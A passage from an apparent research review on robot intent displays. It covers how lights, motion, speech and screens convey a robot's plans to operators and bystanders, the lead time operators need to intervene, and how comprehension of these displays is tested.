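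Bystanders have trouble understanding a robot's lights partly because they lack experience with them, and a single demonstration can help. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes an experiment in which people met a robot with LED turn signals in a hallway. The robot and the person got in each other's way 90% of the time when the person had not seen the signal before, but only 20% of the time when the robot had first signalled and turned at the far end of the hallway, where the person could watch. A visitor may never see the demonstration that a warehouse worker sees many times a day.

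How people read a robot's signal seems to depend on their experience with that signal rather than with robots in general. *How can simple lights be used in low DOF factory robots* found that knowing the robots, or even working on them, may not predict how people read their lights. An engineer who finds a light's meaning obvious is therefore a poor judge of how a visitor will interpret it.

### Coworkers are in between

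Amazon's researchers have studied people who work near mobile robots without controlling them. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, combine five small studies:

- four focus groups, with 24 workers in total;
- a shift that one of the researchers worked moving carts, with no robots present;
- walks around an experimental robot with turn lights, with 16 participants;
- walks among Proteus robots with eight workers, and a discussion with three general managers;
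- sessions in which 20 workers and managers acted out encounters, some of them playing the robot.

Above all, workers wanted the robot to move predictably, in straight lines, with few jerks and no sudden reversing. They wanted a simple signal, such as a blinker, when its direction was unclear. Many also wanted to know when the robot had detected them, and most of the acting groups suggested that it stop briefly to show this. A pedestrian could use all of these cues.

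But the workers also wanted to know the robot's destination, which a pedestrian rarely needs. One participant proposed a sign on the back of Proteus with the number of the chute it was heading for, such as 1207. A worker who knows the building, unlike a visitor, could tell from that number whether the robot will turn off before it reaches her or whether she will have to squeeze her cart past it.

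The workers also drew conclusions that the robots' movements did not support. When one robot stopped for no apparent reason, a participant took this as a sign of good brakes and thought it could probably stop for a person. Even if the brakes were good, the participant had no way of knowing whether the robot's sensors would detect a person. If a robot signals that it has detected someone, designers need to tie that signal to the detection itself, so that people don't have to guess from a stop that may have had another cause.

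These findings describe what people said they wanted, and Fraune and Knepper had not yet tested their recommendations in operation. Those people also shared training, safety rules and knowledge of the building. Fraune and Knepper point out that this makes a warehouse different from a pavement, so robots should signal the chute number only indoors.

### When both audiences see the same signal

One signal can serve different kinds of people if they all need the same information. In *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), 40 participants met automated cars in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars. A band of light around the car pulsed when the car was going to give way. In all three roles, people generally felt safer and found the situation less demanding with the light than without it. However, in every role they were outside the automated car and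 only needed to know whether it would let them go. The car they had to deal with also always gave way to them, so the experiment could not test what happens when the light is meant for somebody else.

Research suggests that it is a serious problem when pedestrians can't tell whom a vehicle's signal is for. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviewed 54 papers on vehicles that signal to pedestrians, and the question of whom a signal is for came up in 30 of them. In some experiments, a signal not aimed at anyone in particular made people more willing to cross even when the vehicle was yielding to someone else.

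One solution is to move the message off the vehicle. In *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle External Communication Using a Multi-Pedestrian VR Simulator*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) had 25 participants cross a virtual street in pairs. They compared signals on the car, on the kerb in front of each pedestrian and in smart glasses. All three were clearer than no signal, but signals on the car sometimes left people unsure who could cross, and those on the kerb and in the glasses often made this clearer. For robots, these results favour sending an operator's messages to her tablet or headset and using the robot's body only for messages that anyone may act on.

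A status light is the most awkward case, because it is on the robot's body but mainly informs people who know the code. The robot in the museum experiment pulsed green for "normal operation", a common convention in industry. To a technician this means there is no fault, but a visitor used to traffic lights may conclude that she can walk in front of the robot. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (2026), people who saw a vehicle's signal lights without any sign of it slowing down were almost evenly split on whether they could cross. Those lights were designed for pedestrians, who would learn even less from a technician's status lamp.

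Bystanders can't judge from colour alone where it is safe to walk. Hetherington and colleagues chose green for their arrows partly because it suggests motion, so a green arrow marked floor that the robot was about to occupy. In the paired street-crossing experiment, green on the kerb marked a place where it was safe to walk. Someone who learned the street-crossing code and then met the robot with green arrows could step into its path.

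It is safer for the robot to signal its own next movement and leave the person to decide what to do. The review of 54 papers notes that design guidance for vehicles has moved in this direction, because a car that displays "Walk" can't guarantee that traffic in the next lane will stop. A warehouse robot can't guarantee that the forklift behind it will stop either. Signalling only the robot's own movement is somewhat less clear, however, since the same review cites evidence that people understand "Walk" faster than "Braking".

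Requests to keep clear are less dangerous than invitations, because a person who wrongly obeys one usually loses only a few seconds. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul walking alongside delivery robots, which used a car horn or the spoken request in the title. People consistently gave way. But the request doesn't include the robot's direction, so a pedestrian still has to guess which side to move to.

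Some messages should not reach bystanders. A hospital robot that announces its whole task aloud might reveal who is getting which medicine. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a paper on robot tutors, points out that even a familiar person who is present should not automatically receive a user's information. Movement is harder to keep private than speech on a headset, because anyone with a view of the robot can see it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents a planner that makes a robot's goal clear to some observers and obscure to others, mainly by having the robot spend more time where the intended observers can see it. This is harder where the two groups' fields of view overlap, as they do in most aisles.

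A single public signal is therefore enough for an imminent movement, provided that a stranger can read it and safely act on her interpretation. A floor arrow showing the next two metres of travel meets both conditions. The robot needs a separate channel to someone with authority to convey the reason for a detour, its uncertainty about aisle 6, the choice between "proceed slowly" and "wait", and anything in code. The operator also benefits from seeing the floor arrow, but she still needs her own display.

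### People who change roles

An operator can become, in effect, a bystander during the same shift. When she puts down her tablet and walks through aisle 6 to lunch, she still knows how the robot behaves, but she no longer sees its plans and may be thinking about something else. She may even be at greater risk than a visitor if she assumes that the robot will wait for her. A system that sends warnings according to job title would fail to warn her when she needs it. Warnings should depend on where she is and what she is doing, and the floor arrow should appear no matter who is in the aisle.

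Changes in the other direction are easier to overlook. When a robot asks for help, as the museum's humanoid did, a visitor who clears the obstacle takes on a small part of the robot's task and is standing directly in front of it when it becomes free to move. Unlike an ordinary passer-by, she needs a warning before the robot restarts and enough time to get clear. It would be better still for the robot to wait until she has left.

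### An operator who is somewhere else

A remote operator may know the robot's plan in detail but have little idea how the robot looks to people on the pavement. According to *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of remote robot operators, people who monitor delivery robots work from camera feeds, either watching for long periods or responding to alerts. A forward camera might not show that sunlight has washed out the floor arrow, or that a pedestrian behind the robot has mistaken its beep for a reversing alarm. People on site can see the pedestrian, but they can't tell whether anyone is watching through the camera or whether waving at it will help.

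The operator's screen therefore needs to show what the robot is signalling to the people around it, as well as what it plans to do. This matters most when the operator intervenes. Suppose the arrow points left, a pedestrian steps to the right, and the operator then orders the robot to go right because she has seen a hole in the pavement. Her order is sensible, but it makes the arrow wrong. The robot should change the arrow first and give people time to react before it moves. It should obey a stop order immediately, though even a stop may surprise a worker following close behind with a heavy cart.

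## When is an intent display comprehensible?

An intent display is comprehensible if it lets the operator say what the robot will do, where, when and why, while she still has time to stop it. She must be able to do this during her ordinary work and without specialist knowledge of robots. The EU rule requires only "a comprehensible manner", but a manufacturer can test a display against this more detailed definition. In the warehouse, a tester could wait for the message about aisle 6 and then ask the operator what the robot will do, where, when and why.

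| Question | Correct answer | Answer that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| What will the robot do next? | Turn right | "It's working normally." |
| Where? | Into aisle 6 | "Somewhere near shelf C." |
| When? | In about five seconds | "Soon." |
| Why? | A pallet blocks aisle 4 | "That way must be quicker." |

The rest of the definition determines how to run the test. The tester has to time the answers, because a correct answer after the turn comes too late to prevent it. The operator should be doing her normal job during the test, since busy people take in less. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on operating unmanned vehicles in which situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. The people tested should also include the person who cleans the robot's sensors.

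### The minimum lead time

To let someone prevent an action, the lead time has to cover noticing the message, reading it, deciding what to do, sending the stop command and stopping the robot. The figures here are invented, for an attentive operator with a stop button within reach:

1.0 s (noticing) + 1.5 s (reading) + 1.5 s (deciding) + 0.3 s (sending) + 0.7 s (stopping) = 5.0 s

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers up to 7.5 metres in those five seconds, or about 7 metres if it brakes evenly over the last 0.7 seconds. It should therefore announce the turn into aisle 6 when it is 7.5 metres from the corner. A robot that is stationary when it makes the announcement does not need to brake, so 4.3 seconds would be enough. Better brakes and a faster network could save one second at most, because the operator needs the other four.

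Machine builders already do a similar calculation for safeguards such as light curtains, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) covers where to place these safeguards, and *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the formula: the person's speed (1.6 metres per second for walking) times the system's response time, plus two extra distances. The formula includes no time for thinking because a light curtain stops the machine without anyone having to make a decision.

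The closest measurements of how long a person needs to respond come from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the request to their first deliberate input, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers also take far longer than others in the same study, so a lead time based on the average would be too short for them.

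In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, and the slowest took 5.55 seconds. The made-up calculation allows 4.3 seconds for the same steps. An operator as slow as the slowest driver would need 6.25 seconds, including braking, and in that time the robot could travel 9.4 metres.

A robot operator could need more or less time to respond than a driver who gets a takeover request. The driver already knows that she has to act, whereas the operator first has to work out whether anything is wrong with the robot's plan. But the operator may only need to stop the robot, while drivers in the same experiment needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control after pressing the button.

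Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long a driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. In the studies that allowed the comparison, the suggested time budgets added an average buffer of 6 seconds to a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But a very early request can look like a false alarm, and the review found that results get worse when the budget is unnecessarily long.

Some real systems give far too little notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. A driver who relied on such a request would probably be too late, however clear its wording.

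### A robot that replans every second

A long lead time is harder to provide if the robot keeps changing its plan. Suppose it recomputes its plan every second, with a 10% chance each time (again an invented figure) of dropping the action it has announced. Only 59% of its announcements would survive five seconds (0.9⁵ = 0.59). For 95% to survive, the chance would have to be about 1%. Also, if the text changes every second, an operator who needs 1.5 seconds to read it will never finish.

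Most replanning changes only details, such as how widely the robot steers around a trolley. The display can leave out these details and change only when the announced action changes. For example, "Driving to shelf C through aisle 6" stays true through many small corrections that would make a display of the exact path wrong.

For larger changes, the designer can make the robot commit to what it has announced. After announcing a turn, it must either make the turn or stop, and any other route requires a new announcement and another five seconds' notice. This slows the robot down, because it will sometimes wait at a corner when a better route is open. Emergency braking has to be exempt, because the robot can't wait five seconds before braking for a person.

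Replanning also makes approvals riskier than stop orders. A stop order makes sense whatever the current plan is. But if the operator presses "proceed" for aisle 6 just as the software switches to aisle 7, the robot could treat her approval as permission for a route she has never seen. The software should tie it to the plan she was shown and ask again if that plan has changed.

### How much to say, and what to say first

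At an assumed reading speed of four words a second, the operator can read six words in 1.5 seconds. "Turning into aisle 6" has four words, so it fits. "Reversing 2 metres, then turning right. Starts in 5 seconds" has ten words and takes 2.5 seconds to read, which raises the minimum lead time to 6 seconds. The message would therefore give too little notice, partly because "Starts in 5 seconds" adds a second of reading. A countdown bar might be a better way to show the time left.

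Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, developed a way to adjust the detail of a robot's spoken account. Their software turned an office robot's route into English and had three settings:

- abstraction, from map coordinates, through distances and turns, to named rooms and corridors;
- locality, meaning the whole route, one building or floor, or the area around a single place;
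- specificity, from a one-sentence overview to a description of every stretch.

The researchers generated accounts of 24 routes using all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction, and overviews averaged 10 to 18. At four words a second, the detailed accounts would take 14 to 26 seconds to read, so they suit a technician investigating a problem better than an operator with a robot approaching. The researchers confirmed that the settings changed the text as intended, but didn't check whether people understood it. Brevity alone doesn't help much. One sample overview gave only the distance and time the robot had travelled on the seventh floor, and the same sentence in the future tense would not tell an operator which corridor to keep clear.

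*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a later system that uses a large language model and has three modes. "Alert" covers only what needs the user's attention, "info" gives a short account without numbers or part names, and "debug" includes everything. The system also avoids repeating earlier messages, which would spare a supervisor of twelve robots a lot of reading.

These settings control the amount of detail, but they don't determine which two facts to choose when there is room for only two. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* treats that choice as a calculation. The software contains a model of the goals that an observer considers possible and of the plans that would achieve them, with cheaper plans counted as more likely. It then looks for the set of actions that would do most to raise the probability the observer gives to the robot's actual goal and plan. In symbols,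 it chooses the message *o* that maximises

log P(*o* | π_R) − log E[P(*o* | π)]

where π_R is the robot's plan and the average E runs over all the plans π that the observer considers possible. The first term rules out false messages, because an action outside the robot's plan has a probability of zero and so a score of minus infinity. The second term favours actions that few other plans contain.

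Suppose the operator thinks the robot is equally likely to be fetching box 212, fetching box 305 or going to its charger. Both boxes are on shelf C, and all three trips go through aisle 6. If the robot is fetching box 212 and displays "driving through aisle 6", the operator still gives the correct task a probability of one in three. "Stopping at shelf C" raises that to one in two, and "picking up box 212" raises it to one.

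The paper's experiment had 10 participants and 12 scenarios. In each scenario, a robot had to collect two coloured objects and leave through one of three doors. The software tended to announce the objects and the door first, and participants identified the goal correctly 85% of the time after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. They needed about half the plan to do as well when the software listed the actions in reverse, and almost all of it when the software listed them in the order the robot would perform them.

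This was a small study, and the software assumed that its model of the participants' expectations was right. Guessing a robot's goal is also a different task from keeping out of its way. In the paper's sample plan, the "informative" order puts the robot's first movement, into the central corridor, sixth of ten, but someone standing in that corridor would want to know about it sooner.

The best order therefore depends on how soon the robot will move. When it accepts a job, the operator usually has time to read the goal, such as "Fetching box 212 for packing station 3." After that she can guess much of the plan, so the display can show mainly imminent movements and anything she would not expect. The action should come before the reason, as in "Turning into aisle 6. Aisle 4 blocked," so that if she reads only the first half, she still gets the part she can act on.

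A robot can also choose a plan that needs less explaining. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu et al., 2018) defines a plan's "t-predictability" as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions can infer all the others. In the paper's example, a robot has to visit five points. The shortest route starts at point 5 and leaves the order of points 1, 2 and 3 unclear, but if the robot starts at point 1, the rest of the sequence is easy to guess. People in an online experiment predicted the remaining order significantly better when the robot planned for t-predictability. The route is less efficient, but the added predictability might justify that in a busy warehouse.

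### What each measure of comprehension misses

Asking people to predict the robot's next action is the most direct test of whether they know what it will do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and asked what it would do next. When the robot displayed text, about 88% of the answers were correct. But the display read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left", so participants could match the words without knowing where or when the robot would turn. Fisac and colleagues set a harder task, in which they paused the robot and asked for the whole remaining sequence. They counted the changes needed to correct each answer, which distinguishes nearly correct answers from mostly wrong ones. Neither test measures whether the person could have stopped the robot in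 time.

The usual test of situation awareness is to pause the task and ask the operator questions, which can cover what, where, when and why. But the pause removes the time pressure. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask the questions while the task continues and time the answers, though a question may draw the operator's attention to something she had missed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares the two methods.

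Operators who answer comprehension questions well may still perform the task poorly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Endsley's review may overstate the link. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise it for selecting results by statistical significance, which tends to inflate the estimate.

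The measure closest to a display's purpose is how long operators take to intervene correctly, which requires checking the intervention as well as timing it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels and could send it to a new position once in each. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next. Novices intervened earliest, so a test of speed alone would have ranked them first, but the robot covered no more ground with their help than it did alone. More experienced people waited longer and achieved more.

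Such a test also needs cases in which the operator should do nothing. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without help. Even a well-designed test measures skill as well as comprehension, because someone can fully understand a plan and still send the robot to a bad place.

For icons and lights, manufacturers can borrow from tests of public symbols. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014) provides a method for testing whether people understand a symbol without any text. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* quotes a draft American standard that requires at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% "critical confusions", which are mistakes that could put someone in danger. The second limit is important for robots. A green arrow on the floor would fail if 6% of people took it as an invitation to walk there, even if 90% understood it. Even the museum robot's red error light, at 77%,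 would have missed the 85% mark, and the protocol says some messages are unlikely ever to reach that mark. Symbol tests also don't measure whether, or how soon, people notice a symbol while working.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread. In the care-robot study in *CoRI*, participants rated statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action", but the questionnaire did not require them to make a prediction. The reported gain in understanding therefore rests on how participants felt. People who are about to be shaved by a robot have good reason to want to feel informed, but feeling informed doesn't establish that they know what the robot will do.

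### Feeling informed and predicting badly

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both how well equipped people felt to judge a robot and how accurate their predictions were. The study showed 112 people, recruited online, videos of real robots attempting household tasks. Before each video, participants received some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated chance of success, the most likely failure, the success rate on a similar task, and a failure that had occurred on a similar task. Each made people feel better equipped to judge the robot, but only the estimated chance of success significantly improved their predictions. Even with that estimate, they were right only 61.9% of the time.

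The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who predicted success every time would probably have done slightly better than the participants did. The researchers inferred the predictions from how strongly people agreed that the robot would succeed, and they counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, which may have lowered the score. On the other hand, the robot's "estimates" were its real success rates, and estimates that a robot made for itself would probably be less accurate.

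Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap when the robot gave no signal. Participants predicted its next action correctly about 14% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing at random among the six answers, yet they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. When the robot leaned or gestured, accuracy rose to 44% but confidence fell to 4.2, so a company that chose between the two designs by confidence would pick the less comprehensible one.

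Research on explanations of AI systems suggests why this happens. *Better Together?* (2024) argues that people rate their understanding relative to the information in front of them. An operator who sees only "Driving through aisle 6" may feel she understands everything because she understands everything on the screen. *Better Together?* recommends also asking people how much information they think they have. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, people become less sure of their understanding when they have to apply it, so it would make sense to ask for the rating after the prediction.

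Ratings have some value. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people best understood the stated content of the explanations they rated easy. But the paper's title refers to another danger, that people read more into an explanation than it contains. "Driving through aisle 6" doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether aisle 6 is clear. A good test would also ask the operator whether the aisle is clear, and would count "I don't know" as the correct answer.

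### Language, training, hearing and sight

The terms in the lead-time sum vary between operators. If someone reads the display's language slowly and needs 3 seconds instead of 1.5, the minimum rises from 5 to 6.5 seconds. A worker with hearing loss or ear defenders may miss a tone and notice the robot's signal only when she happens to look up. An operator with poor eyesight takes longer to read the display, and one who can't tell red from green may not understand a light whose signals differ only in colour. Cohen and colleagues list language, noise and the viewer's position among the practical limits of text and speech, although both did very well in their videos.

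The effect of age is less clear. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers took longer to resume control and another that found no significant difference. In a third study, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. This suggests that designers should be careful about testing only on young colleagues, although it doesn't show that older people need the longer notice.

Training mostly affects how people interpret a display and what they decide to do. ISO has a separate symbol test for people who already know what the symbol stands for, which would be fair for a maintenance technician but not for a cleaner. In the tunnel experiment, most participants wanted the robot to ask explicitly when it needed help. Novices felt this most strongly, while experienced participants were more willing to judge for themselves. A display for both groups could include the request and let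 experts turn it off, as long as that doesn't also hide the robot's plan.

An average can conceal these differences. Imagine a test with 20 operators in which the 17 who read the display's language well all answer correctly and the other three all fail. The result is 85%, exactly the pass mark for symbols, even though the display is useless to three of the operators. Manufacturers should therefore report results separately for each group that will use the machine, and recruit enough people from the smaller groups to make those results reliable.

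## Which channels should carry the message?

A robot can announce that it is about to turn into aisle 6 through its movement, a light, a tone, speech, a screen, a projector, an augmented-reality headset or a push against the operator's hand. These channels differ in how much they can express, how quickly a person takes it in, and the conditions in which they fail. Sunlight washes out an arrow projected on the floor, ear defenders block a tone, and a tablet is little use to someone looking at the box she is packing.

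### Movement that reveals the goal

Movement needs no extra hardware and reaches anyone who can see the robot, but efficient movement is often ambiguous. Suppose the robot is at shelf C, where boxes 212 and 305 stand near each other. If its arm takes the shortest path to box 212, the first half of the reach looks much like a reach for box 305.

Legible motion is movement shaped so that an observer can infer the goal early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined it mathematically. Their model assumes an observer who expects the robot to reach its goal cheaply, where "cost" can mean path length or some other measure of effort. As the robot moves, she compares how well its path so far fits each possible goal. Her belief in a goal G is proportional to

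P(G) × exp(V_start − C − V_left)

where P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, V_start is the cheapest cost from the starting point to G, C is the cost so far, and V_left is the cheapest cost still to go. If the robot has wasted nothing on its way to G, the exponent is zero. The bigger the detour, the more negative the exponent and the weaker her belief.

Suppose the two boxes are equally likely and reaching either one from the start costs 2.0. On the direct path to box 212, after a cost of 1.0, the remaining cost is 1.0 to box 212 and 1.4 to box 305. The exponents are 0 and −0.4, which give weights of 1 and 0.67. Halfway through the reach, the observer's belief in box 212 is therefore 1 / 1.67, or 0.60, only slightly above the 0.50 she started with.

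Suppose the arm first swings away from box 305. After the same cost of 1.0, the remaining cost is 1.2 to box 212 and 2.4 to box 305. The weights are 0.82 and 0.25, and her belief in box 212 rises to 0.77. But the total cost of the path is 2.2 instead of 2.0, an increase of 10%.

To compare whole paths, a planner averages the observer's belief in the true goal over time and gives the early moments more weight. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes this score as

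∫ P(true goal | path so far) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where f(t) is the weight at time t. Take three moments with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the direct path produces beliefs of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.85, it scores 0.60. If the curved path produces 0.65, 0.77 and 0.90, it scores 0.73.

An observer who already knows the goal expects the robot to take the most efficient path, and Dragan and colleagues call a path "predictable" if it matches that expectation. A path is "legible" if an observer can infer the goal from the movement, and making a path more legible can make it less predictable. An operator who has just read "Fetching box 212" on her tablet learns nothing from an exaggerated swing of the arm and may wonder what it is avoiding. Exaggerated movement is most useful to someone who has no other way of knowing the goal.

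### How well legible motion works

The benefit was real but small in the first large test. For *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and the researchers scored them on speed and accuracy together. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, against 2.5 for random guessing. The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

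The effect is small partly because the planner relies on a guess about what each observer expects. Other participants rated how well a path matched the one they had imagined. For the dot and the human they preferred the direct path, as the theory predicts, but for HERB they did not. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

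More exaggeration helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 people, Dragan and Srinivasa varied the limit on how inefficient the dot's path could be. Legibility rose with the limit up to a moderate level, then levelled off. The researchers also showed 90 people the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

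These were videos, but in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also had people work with a physical robot. Her results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved people's performance and made the collaboration more fluent, with higher ratings for trust and comfort.

How legible a motion is also depends on where the observer stands. A sideways swing that is obvious from above may be almost invisible to someone at the end of the aisle, because the arm moves along her line of sight. Two people at opposite ends of an aisle may need different paths, so *Legibot* (2024) plans a service robot's path for one chosen observer's position. A remote supervisor sees the robot through a camera, so the planner would have to use the camera's position. *SLOT-V* (2022) trains a model of the observer from examples instead of using a hand-written formula, as earlier planners did.

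Observers sometimes need to infer something other than the robot's goal. A worker who meets the robot in an aisle, for example, mostly wants to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway paths that reveal the robot's goal with paths that reveal its passing side, to test the hypothesis that the passing side is more useful. As the title indicates, distraction also changes how legible motion affects people, and someone who isn't watching the robot can't infer anything from the shape of its path.

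Legible motion also can't warn operators that the robot is about to move, because it works only once the robot is moving. It can only show them where the movement will end.

### Legible motion when the operator shares control

In shared control, a person steers a robot with a joystick while software infers her target and helps her reach it. She can't see which target the software has inferred, so she may keep steering even when it is the right one.

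In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the robot's help itself to show the user which target the robot has inferred. Thirty times a second, their software scores each possible movement by how close it would bring the robot to that target. It also scores the movement's legibility, which is how much likelier the movement would be from a person aiming for that target than from one aiming for the most easily confused alternative. The software adds the two scores, with an adjustable weight on legibility, and chooses the best movement. As its confidence in the target rises and the robot gets closer, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20%. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot finishes the reach alone.

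The researchers first tried this in a simulation with 20 people, who steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the researchers paused the simulation and asked which target the software had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right in 54% of trials, about the rate expected from guessing. With a moderate weight on legibility they were right in 96%, and with a high weight in 99%. Participants rated collaboration no better with the high weight than with the moderate one, and some found the more exaggerated behaviour too assertive.

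Fifteen people then steered a real six-jointed arm towards one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their effort on the control stick by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. The task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm no longer took the shortest path. The evidence on comprehension comes from the simulation, because pausing the real arm to ask participants what they understood could have been unsafe.

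These results are better than the early ones for legible motion, but the participants had an easier job than a supervisor has. They knew which target they wanted and only had to check whether the software had inferred the same one. A supervisor has to work out the robot's own goal, often from more than two possibilities. Liu and colleagues also did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make that mistake easier to see, but near the target the operator would have only a fifth of the control to correct it until the software revised its estimate.

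There is less research on people who supervise a robot and correct it afterwards. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that little earlier work had examined how legible motion affects the corrections people give.

### When the path is only a suggestion

A robot can also use its path to influence a coworker's choice. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, had 30 people carry an object to a robot at one of four handover points. The robot either followed the person, went to where it predicted they would be, or steered towards a point closer to itself. In the last case, the "visual signal" was the robot's movement, with no lamp or screen.

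The steering often worked. Of the trials that ended at one of the two points nearer the robot, 54% began with the person heading for an outer point and changing course without a word. In another 30%, the robot gave way and went to the person's predicted destination, and in the other 16% it slowed down and asked the person to choose. Participants felt that the steering robot influenced their decisions more than the other two versions did, and they rated its contribution to performance and fluency higher than that of the robot that simply followed them. But trials with it took 8.3 seconds longer on average. One participant thought at first that it was going to the wrong place and only later realised it was guiding her.

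That confusion arises because the software steers the robot towards a weighted average of the person's predicted destination and the robot's preferred one. With equal weights, the robot would head for a spot halfway between them, where it doesn't plan to go. This may be acceptable in a handover, where both sides can adjust and the robot drives at 0.35 metres per second. But such a path is a poor intent display for an operator who needs to know what the robot will do, because she can't tell whether it is a suggestion or a plan.

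### Lights

A light is visible from far away, and someone who has learned the code can read it at a glance. It can show left or right, stop or go, normal or faulty, but it can't practically convey a destination and the reason for it, such as "aisle 6, because a pallet blocks aisle 4".

Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, searched for experiments on how robots use light to show their operating state. Only 10 of the 3,388 articles that their search returned met their criteria. The robots varied the colour, the pattern and the speed of the pattern to show one of four states:

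| State | Studies | Usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by an obstacle | 3 | Red |
| Error | 3 | Red, sometimes orange or yellow |
| Wants no interaction | 3 | Red |
| Wants interaction | 4 | Mostly green |

In one experiment, people explained a blocked robot's behaviour more accurately when it pulsed red than when it had no light. In another, red and orange lights conveyed an error better than blue or green. The pattern and its speed made no significant difference to the message, although a faster pattern can make a message seem more urgent.

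The table also shows the weakness of the code, because red can stand for three different states. Riener and colleagues found no study that had tested several overlapping states together. The museum experiment by Schreiter and colleagues doesn't fill that gap, because its questionnaire had no separate answer for a blocked path and so could not show whether people distinguished it from a fault. Green is ambiguous too, since it meant normal operation on the museum robot and an invitation to interact on three of the robots in the review.

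Some operators also find it hard to distinguish colours. Riener and colleagues cite estimates that about 8% of white men and up to 6.5% of Chinese and Japanese men have trouble telling red from green. At the 8% rate, a crew of 20 men has an 81% chance of including at least one man with this difficulty (1 − 0.92²⁰). Designers can address this by giving each message its own position or pattern as well as its own colour.

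All four states in the review describe the robot's condition rather than a planned action. The closest evidence on announcing a movement comes from turn signals, which strangers often misread but can learn from a demonstration. Trained coworkers would probably read them better, but they would still have to be looking at the robot, and bright sunlight, a rack or a tinted visor can hide the lamp.

### Tones and speech

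Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, and *Designing Intent* (2025), a framework for robots in industrial workplaces, notes that it can also convey urgency. A plain beep conveys little else, so if twelve robots share the same beep, the operator may look at the wrong one.

Speech can carry all six levels of the message, from the next movement to the conditions for a change of plan, but it is slow. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 2.5 words a second, "Turning into aisle 6" takes 1.6 seconds to hear and 1 second to read. Twelve robots that each spoke this sentence every 30 seconds would fill 38 seconds of every minute. An operator who missed the aisle number also couldn't go back to hear it again.

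*Mirror Skin* (2025) lists two other weaknesses of speech: it can be ambiguous, and noise from the surroundings or the robot can drown it out. The meaning of "the box on the left," for example, depends on which way the listener is facing. A headset partly solves the noise problem, but it may also block out a shout or a forklift's horn.

### Speech compared with a screen

The most direct comparison of speech and screens comes from shared control. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, asked 25 people to steer a robot arm with a game controller. In one task they put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the other they picked three items out of a clutter of six objects and put them in the right recycling bins. The software that inferred their target and helped them was the same throughout, and only the feedback changed:

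- a single box on a tablet around the object that the software had inferred;
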